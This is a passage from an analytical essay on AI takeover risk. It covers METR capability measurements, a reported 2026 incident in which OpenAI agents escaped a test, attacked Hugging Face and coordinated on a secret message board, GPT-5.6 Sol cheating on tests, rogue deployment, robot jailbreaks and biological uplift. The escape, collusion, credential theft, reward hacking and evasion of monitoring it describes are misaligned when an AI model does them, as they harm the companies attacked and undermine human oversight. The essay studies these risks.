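A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how far ahead an agent can plan or how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The measure is still relevant to takeover, because METR uses tasks whose steps build on each other and would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a long task.

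METR's recent time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions so often that its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out a 60% reduction.

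Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks never involve working with or against other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. These omissions matter even more for takeover than for office work, because a system trying to escape human control would face opponents, and one mistake could expose it.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker where the work takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical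 arguments.

Estimates of the length of task that agents can handle are lower when based on real work than on METR's tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for badly specified tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are more than 30 times longer. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

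Both figures can be true, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent may complete nearly half of three-hour tasks but be 80% reliable only on tasks of 16 minutes or less. Naam's figure is more relevant to work that has to go right almost every time, while OpenAI's is more relevant when someone checks the results or the agent can try again, as is often the case when breaking into computers.

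### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CyberScoop, they planted malicious data in a dataset so that one of Hugging Face's machines would run their code, then stole credentials for the company's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

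The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. This fits the argument about persistence, though one incident can't show how much that training contributed. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to analyse what happened between 7 and 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), their 91-page analysis focuses on a secret message board that the agents used to coordinate the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, which would make it a very elaborate case of reward hacking.

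OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI's supervision of its own tests was partly to blame. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

So LLM agents can work together to take harmful actions that nobody authorised against real companies. There is now a real example of the collusion that Bengio and colleagues warned about, which sounded rather abstract when applied to narrow systems. The message board is also evidence against Drexler's view that collusion between AI systems is fragile, although it comes from one internal test with little supervision, where collusion is probably easiest.

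The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents could have taken over anything larger, or were trying to. Breaking in and staying in control are quite different problems. Suppose an agent tries 20 possible weaknesses, each with a 10% chance of letting it in. Its chance of getting in somewhere is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%,$$

even though most of its attempts fail. Now suppose it has to stay hidden, and each action has a 1% chance of alerting someone. It gets through 20 actions unnoticed about 82% of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about 0.004% of the time. Unreliable agents can therefore be good burglars long before they could run a secret campaign lasting months.

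That 1% is not fixed, however. The secrets the agents could read at OpenAI included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Reading the credentials does not switch the sensors off, but an agent that did switch them off would make each further action less likely to alert anyone.

METR had already examined a small version of this possibility before the attack. Its first Frontier Risk Report covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Starting a few unauthorised copies is a step in most takeover scenarios, but to take over, the agents would also have to keep the copies running, gain resources and defeat people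 trying to stop them.

METR is somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour has been so obvious. OpenAI's internal monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and METR reasons that it would probably catch something more serious too. But METR also warns, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that a future model with a much cleaner record might be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore could not treat an absence of incidents next year as proof that the models had become safer.

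### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI system could also contribute to catastrophe by helping people build a more dangerous one, and LLM agents are already doing a good deal of that work. OpenAI's success rates are partial evidence of this, although the company measured its own agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

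Anthropic's threshold for this kind of acceleration is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). Sceptics could fairly cite this as evidence that a company with every reason to notice a doubling had not found one, but the evidence is not very strong. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, it found that the case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that provided little information about the overall risk.

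METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

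METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants. METR found few fully autonomous contributions, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing signs that these "will play a larger role soon".

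In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling for the company as a whole. Suppose half the time between one model and the next goes on waiting for training runs, which AI does not shorten, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The overall speed-up is then

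$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8.$$

Anthropic's August denial now looks doubtful, but METR hasn't clearly refuted it. The estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly on the threshold, the interval extends well above and below it, and the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. The index also covers only tasks with easily checked answers, and METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

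People also disagree about the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't settle this and have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details would help other companies go faster, which may well be true.

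Results were less dramatic in a more open test. METR had six models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5 made no real progress. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% reduction, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Easy gains were scarce because the models started from a version that people had already improved many times. The test also did not include Anthropic's newest internal models.

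METR's findings alarmed many people who already worried about takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also reports that most people in that community still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. A doubling of progress on checkable tasks doesn't show that the pace will double again. The next doubling might depend on choosing good research directions, which takes judgment, and the models were weakest at judgment in METR's November tests.

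### Two sceptical arguments

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a new species that might get out of hand. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society a great deal. A better AI method has no effect until somebody builds a product from it and organisations learn to use it. This is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because losing practice games does no harm, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of gradually harder trials. They also argue that benchmarks favour whatever is easy to measure, so high scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do professional work.

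Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. They would expect both the gap between METR's tests and Naam's figures and the failure of models to design useful evaluations. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by that failure.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They see both benefits and risks as coming mainly from the deployment of AI, so they don't think the speed of progress in AI methods matters directly. But OpenAI had not deployed the model that did most of the damage, and never meant to. The safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as medical regulators and cautious customers, apply to products, so they did not protect Hugging Face's servers from that model. Nor do they apply to AI research inside a laboratory, where the developer is its own customer and can adopt a new model on the day it finishes training. Their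 argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but much weaker for the few companies where a takeover would be most likely to start.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led Meta's AI research for many years, has argued in talks that LLMs are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is

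$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions fit a chatbot better than an agent. A scaffold lets a model run its code, read the error message and fix the fault, so it can recover from many errors. As a rough check, OpenAI reports a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If errors simply accumulated with length, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and the second figure would be about 21%.

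Part of that difference arises because tasks vary in difficulty, as they also do in METR's data. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from accumulating slips, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Failures seem to depend more on whether a model can do a particular task at all than on how many tokens it has to produce.

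LeCun also argues that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world works, and that LLMs therefore won't lead to human-level intelligence. Nothing in the evidence from 2026 refutes this. But a system could fall well short of human intelligence overall and still be dangerous in an environment made of text and code, as Hugging Face discovered. LeCun's argument supports the view that LLMs would struggle with the parts of a takeover that happen away from computers, unless they could get people to do those parts.

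### A language model that only translates

Suppose a company sells a translator like the one Drexler imagined, built on a general LLM. It has no tools, no loop and no memory of earlier documents. Such products are common, partly because LLMs have made translation programs relatively easy to build, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

In operation, the translator has breadth but almost no agency and very little access. Millidge doubted that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would pose much danger of takeover by itself, because he found none of the proposed ways it could do so very convincing. A translator has still less room to act, because the user's document determines what it should say. It could in principle slant its translations of documents such as diplomatic letters, but to achieve anything it would have to recognise which letters mattered and slant them consistently,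 with no memory of the earlier ones. Anyone who read both languages could also notice the slant.

Such a translator's takeover risk is much closer to the tumour classifier's than to a coding agent's. But the classifier is safe because its network's abilities are limited, while the translator, like a radiology product built on a general model, is safe only as long as nobody changes the software around its network. A document it is given to translate can also contain instructions, which a general model will sometimes follow instead of translating. Without tools, the model can only respond with text, although that text might be something the developers did not want anyone to have.

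The company could remove most of these problems by selling only a small network trained on the large model's translations, much as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If somebody connected that network to a code shell and told it to make money, it would translate the instruction instead of carrying it out.

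## Physical action, tested on robots and self-driving cars

A language model that breaks into a power company's computers may be able to cut off the electricity, but it can't replace a burnt-out transformer without a body. Robots have bodies and can crush or run over people, so they are more dangerous than chatbots to anyone nearby, but that doesn't necessarily make an existential catastrophe more likely.

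### Harm that stays put and harm that spreads

Suppose there are $N$ machines, and each can do at most $h$ of harm before somebody stops it. The total harm $H$ then satisfies

$$H \le Nh.$$

The machines could do a thousand times as much harm only if there were a thousand times as many of them, or if people were much slower to stop them. Harm that spreads isn't limited in this way. If each case causes $R$ new ones, the first case leads to about $R^k$ cases in round $k$. With $R = 2$, that is more than eight billion cases in round 33.

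Viruses and computer worms can spread like this because they copy themselves using the living cells or computers they infect. Robots can't do that at present, because each one needs motors, bearings, batteries and chips from a long chain of suppliers. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, going from a thousand to a billion would take about 20 years, while copying a language model to another computer takes minutes or hours.

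Robots are also easy to see. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a secret message board, but nobody could hide an assembly line that way. Most humanoid robots run for only a few hours on a battery, and people control the electricity they need to recharge. People also fix them when their joints wear out or their cameras get dirty. These limits may not last, since engineers are working on all of them, but for now a body makes an AI system slower and easier to stop.

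### Three machines

A factory arm on a fixed programme is the simplest kind of robot. An engineer stores a list of positions. The controller reads the angle of each joint, compares it with the stored angle, and drives the motor to shrink the difference, then moves on to the next position. Many of these arms have no camera and learn nothing, but they can still kill people. In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts.

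A self-driving car's software uses cameras and other sensors to locate the vehicles and people around it, predicts what each will do, chooses a path, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. It repeats this many times a second as its surroundings change, until the trip ends. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. Their task is limited to taking passengers from one place to another inside a service area.

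The most general of the three is a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model. This is a neural network that takes in images and a written instruction and puts out motor commands. RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, works roughly like this:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture, and a person types an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl".
2. The network predicts a short string of tokens, just as a language model does, but the tokens stand for a small movement of the arm and gripper.
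3. The robot makes the movement and takes another picture.
4. The cycle repeats until the network predicts the token for "stop".

If $I$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the parts of the movement, the network computes

$$p(a \mid I, \ell) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(a_i \mid I, \ell, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

RT-2 divides the range of each part of the movement into 256 steps, so a position becomes a number that the network can predict like a word. Developers can therefore take a model already trained on web data and train it further on recordings of robots. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, counts robot models like this as general-purpose AI, as the international report does.

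Driving software can also run on a general model. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model that is built on Google's general model Gemini and outputs the car's path as text. A car running EMMA would do the same job as any other robotaxi, but its network would contain knowledge of much more than roads.

### How safely the cars drive

Waymo's researchers compared the company's cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The human crash rates came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which someone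 reported an injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, also found a large, though smaller, difference. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. This figure rests on only 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS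 also had to judge from written reports which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and different judgments would have changed the figures somewhat.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show how often any company's cars crash.

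Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Deaths are still too rare for a good comparison, because at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have only about three over the same distance.

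There is good evidence, within those limits, that these cars are safer than human drivers, but this matters little for existential risk. Crashes involving human drivers kill over a million people worldwide every year, and this doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Self-driving cars wouldn't threaten it either, even if they were several times worse than people.

### One error in thousands of cars

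Cars that share software can all fail at once, which human drivers rarely do. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet an unusual road sign, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. About ten will get it wrong, and more than 20 would be surprising. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of misreading the sign. The average is still ten errors, but if the software misreads the sign, all 1,000 cars make the same mistake.

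Waymo has had several faults of this kind. The company filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, after its cars drove past stopped school buses. The fault came from an August 2025 software release and affected 3,067 vehicles. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses, and the release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while children might still have been crossing.

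Three more rounds of recalls followed within a year. One concerned standing water (NHTSA, 2026), and one concerned construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The last applied to the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

| Report or announcement | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive past a stopped school bus |
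| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down, then drive into standing water |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes, or move off despite a police officer's hand signals |

On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June, but cars entered closed construction zones again in the autumn. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

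The school-bus fix is in doubt too. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator has opened an investigation because most of the incidents happened after the update. The fix clearly didn't solve the whole problem, but it may have helped, because the period since the update is much longer than the period before it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentions a separate investigation into a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

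These faults recurred across Waymo's fleet but didn't spread beyond it. The first known school-bus incident was on 22 September 2025, and Waymo finished installing its update on 17 November. In those 56 days, the fault could affect no more cars than Waymo owned. An infection that doubled every three days would have grown about 400,000-fold in the same time. Waymo and its regulators have time to spend eight weeks on a fault, and even to get the first repair wrong.

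Sabotage could be much worse than a fault. Suppose an attacker took control of all 4,488 cars, and each killed ten people before somebody stopped it. About 45,000 people would die, more than die on American roads in a year. If 100 million cars took their software from one company, the same rate would mean a billion deaths. The real number would be far lower because people would stay indoors, and humanity would survive either way. Still, a single channel for updating a very large fleet deserves much more protection than any one car.

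### What general robots can do, and how people test them

RT-2 showed why developers want language models in robots. With unfamiliar objects or surroundings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. When a researcher asked which object in front of it could be used as a hammer, it picked a rock. No one had trained the robot to do this, and it presumably drew on what its language model had learned from the web.

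Later models are more practical. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, although it didn't always succeed. Later that year the company used reinforcement learning to improve a successor, which made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for two hours. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses one model to make a plan, search the web if necessary, and write instructions, and a second model to turn those instructions into movements.

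The companies ran these demonstrations themselves on tasks they had chosen, and making coffee is much easier than maintaining a power station. But robots are improving, so their clumsiness probably won't remain a good reason to think they are harmless.

A robot of this kind must avoid hitting people, which ordinary sensors and force limits can help with whatever the language model does. It must also recognise instructions that would hurt someone even if the robot carried them out smoothly. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this ability with questions about risky situations, some based on hospital injury reports. The best method in the original paper gave acceptable answers 84.3% of the time. The benchmark only tests judgment, so a good score doesn't show that a robot would act on its answers in a real kitchen.

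Deliberate attacks have exposed weaknesses much better than accidents have. In 2024 Robey and colleagues used one language model to write prompts to trick the language models controlling three robots, including a commercial robot dog. They got all three to accept harmful instructions, such as running into people and delivering a bomb. Someone with a bomb could also deliver it with a remote-controlled toy car, so one such robot adds little danger. The result matters more if millions of these robots are in use, because one successful prompt might work on every robot that runs the same model.

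Google's robots use one model to plan and another to turn instructions into movements. The risk of takeover lies with the planning model, since the movement model looks only a little way ahead. The planning model has broad knowledge, a goal and access to the web, so it raises the same worries as any other language-model agent, and the robot's arms give it another tool.

### Weapons and swarms

Loitering munitions, which are weapons that choose their own targets, date from the 1980s. They circle over an area until their sensors detect something such as an enemy radar, then crash into it. They are designed to be lethal, but their abilities are too narrow for them to take over anything.

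Swarms are harder to dismiss because small drones, unlike most machines, can be built quickly. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones in 2024, most of which needed a human pilot. At that rate, building one drone for each of the world's eight billion people would take about 4,000 years, and even at a hundred times that rate it would take 40. The factories would also be large, fixed targets. A swarm could destroy an army or a city, but using drones to hunt down everyone on Earth would be an extremely inefficient way to cause extinction.

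The stronger arguments against autonomous weapons are about who decides to use force. Grey and Segerie describe the pressure to hand these decisions to machines. Jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator, so armies want weapons that can carry on alone. Once one side's weapons react in fractions of a second, the other side can't wait for a person to decide either. Two automated defence systems might escalate a clash in the same way that automated trading helped set off a stock-market crash in 2010, when some shares briefly fell to a cent.

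In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly decided that it was false. An automatic system might have passed the warning on. Grey and Segerie also cite experiments in which language models in simulated conflicts tended to escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons. The models were making choices in a game, so the experiments are weak evidence about what armies would do, but they are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions. In this scenario, most of the damage would come from existing nuclear weapons, and the AI system involved might have no body.

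Human soldiers can also refuse orders. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd, or stay in office after losing an election, needs thousands of people to go along with it. A ruler with an army of obedient machines wouldn't need them, and a regime that no longer depended on anyone's loyalty might be very hard to remove. This seems the most plausible way for autonomous weapons to contribute to humanity permanently losing the ability to shape its future. The weapons would have to be numerous and under one person's control, but they wouldn't have to be intelligent.

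Supporters of autonomous weapons argue, perhaps correctly, that machines could follow the laws of war more consistently than frightened or angry soldiers, and so kill fewer civilians. But a weapon that hits only what its commander selects is, if anything, more useful to a would-be dictator.

Lavender shows that an AI system's danger depends little on whether it has a body. According to press reports that Grey and Segerie cite, the Israeli military used this software to score Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which someone became a target. The army disputes this account and describes Lavender as a database for analysts. If the reports are accurate, the software did much the same kind of calculation as a program that gives mammograms a risk score, and the two differ mainly in how people used the scores.

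### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory connects robot arms to software that chooses the next experiment. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, although other scientists disputed that the materials were new. The A-Lab's arms and furnaces are about as dangerous as those in a factory.

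However, the limit on harm from $N$ machines assumes that the harm stops when the machines do. A robotic laboratory's products can outlast it, and if a product can reproduce, as a virus can, even one slow, stationary robot can cause harm beyond that limit. The safety of such a laboratory therefore depends mainly on the biology and chemistry of what it can make. A laboratory that can make only ceramics belongs in the same category as factory arms.

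### What happens when AI no longer needs workers

Robots already help to build robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own machines in its factories for decades. People still design the products, supply the parts and fix whatever the machines can't. Suppose that running the power stations, mines and chip factories that an AI system relies on takes $L$ workers, and that robots can do a share $c$ of the work. The number of people still needed is

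$$(1-c)L.$$

If $L$ is ten million, robots that can do 90% of the work leave a million jobs for people. At 99% there are 100,000, and at 99.9% there are 10,000. People stop being needed only when $c$ reaches 1, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

This dependence, which Bengio and colleagues also point out, is a form of protection. An AI system that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so even a hostile system would have a reason to keep people alive. General-purpose robots would gradually remove this reason. On this view, a company that makes an excellent household robot contributes to existential risk even if the robot never injures anyone.

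Robots add to this risk only if a capable general AI system commands them. Even a billion dishwashing robots would not add to it without such a system, but with one, robots could multiply the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI gains enough power to defeat all human resistance, and a 5% chance that it could then survive without people. The chance of both is 0.05%. If robots raise the 5% to 50% and leave the 1% unchanged, the chance of both rises tenfold, to 0.5%.

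The need for human labour was never a complete protection, either. A system that needed 10,000 technicians could pay, deceive or threaten them, and 10,000 people would be much easier to control than ten million. The need for labour also protects people's lives better than their control of the future, because a system might keep everyone alive and working while it made all the important decisions. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and it would require no robots.

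A government that needs its citizens to run the railways and pay taxes has to give some weight to what they want, because they can strike. If robots did nearly all the work, citizens would lose that leverage, whether an AI system, a company or a president owned the robots.

### Which robots are low-risk

Factory arms and warehouse robots with fixed tasks belong in the low-risk group, and so do self-driving cars with a bounded task. They would belong there even if their accident records were much worse. A very large fleet is low-risk only if nobody can take over every vehicle at once. Staggered updates, a brake that works without the network, and more than one software supplier would help.

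Today's general robots are also low-risk, but for less dependable reasons. There are few of them, they are slow, and they still make many mistakes. All three could change, and the most important change might not be visible from outside. A household robot that now folds laundry could keep the same arms but receive, overnight, a much more capable planning model, a goal that runs for months, and a connection to a million other robots.

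Robots that could maintain and reproduce the whole industrial system would not be low-risk, even if each one were harmless on its own, because they would remove one of the few ways in which AI systems still depend on people. Autonomous weapons are already outside the low-risk group. Their danger depends partly on who will command them in ten years, which can't be established by a safety test like the one that shows a robotaxi stops for school buses.

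## Hazardous knowledge, tested on biological and chemical models

Biology is the clearest exception to the rule that narrow AI is safe. Somebody might use a virus genome designed by a model to start an epidemic, even if the model has no goals, memory or internet connection and so cannot take over anything. The argument from scope doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what a system could do by itself.

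Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general intelligence but argues that the risk from biological weapons doesn't. An expert who wants to make such a weapon needs only a model that is good at biology. If AI keeps progressing unevenly, the first society-wide disaster may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what the expert could already do.

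### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what other tools already allow. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. If $p_0$ is the chance of success with the internet alone and $p_1$ is the chance with AI as well, researchers usually report the ratio $p_1/p_0$. The danger to everyone else depends more on the difference, multiplied by the number of people $n$ who try:

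$$\text{extra successes} = n\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

A large uplift for novices could matter less than a small one for experts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 novices try to make a weapon, and AI raises each one's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million. That is a fivefold uplift, but it adds only 0.04 expected successes. If 50 experts also try, and AI raises each one's chance from 2% to 3%, the uplift is only 1.5 times, but it adds 0.5 expected successes. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers.

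The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future laboratory trial found that language models made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that this likelihood would rise less than novices' success, because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak.

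### Design tools and language models

A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or proposes biological structures. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that such models replace some of the trial and error of laboratory research with predictions. Instead of testing hundreds of variants of a protein, a researcher can test the few that the model ranks highest. The same tool can help design proteins for a therapy or for a weapon.

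Biological and chemical models mostly help people who already know what to ask for and have a laboratory to make it in. They may therefore increase the maximum possible harm by letting an expert make something worse than anything found in nature. An LLM is more likely to increase the number of people who can do harm, because it explains things in ordinary language and answers questions when an experiment goes wrong.

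The division between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools is becoming less clear. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes general-purpose agents that can operate these tools on a user's behalf. Someone who couldn't run a protein-design program could ask an agent to run it. There is little research on how much difference this makes, and the user would still have to recognise a bad design and do the laboratory work.

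### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The best-known demonstration of misuse involved a generative model that Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used to propose new drugs. The software scored each proposed molecule and penalised predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, the team reversed the penalty so that the program favoured toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new. The team published the result in 2022 as a warning.

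Both before and after the change, the system searched for molecules with a high score, and people decided what the score rewarded. This makes it a good counterexample to the idea that a system without goals of its own must be harmless. It was also narrow and had a beneficial purpose.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how dangerous the molecules were. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, stresses that nobody made or tested any of them. Toxicity predictions can be wrong, and some of the molecules might be impossible to make or might break down immediately. A shortage of poisons has never been the main obstacle to chemical warfare, since governments have known how to make effective ones for a century. The experiment showed that turning a medical tool towards harm can be very easy, but it did not test the harder parts of making a weapon.

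### Virus genomes that worked

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA instead of text, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages. These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, the team then made and tested 285 designs, and 16 of them worked. The study first appeared in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

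A genome is difficult to design because its parts must work together, so a change to one protein may require changes to several others. One of the working designs included a protein from a distant relative of the natural virus, a swap human engineers had tried and failed to make. Some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural one.

A success rate of 16 in 285 is about 5.6%. If each design has that chance independently, a researcher who tests 50 has a probability of

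$$1 - 0.944^{50} \approx 94\%$$

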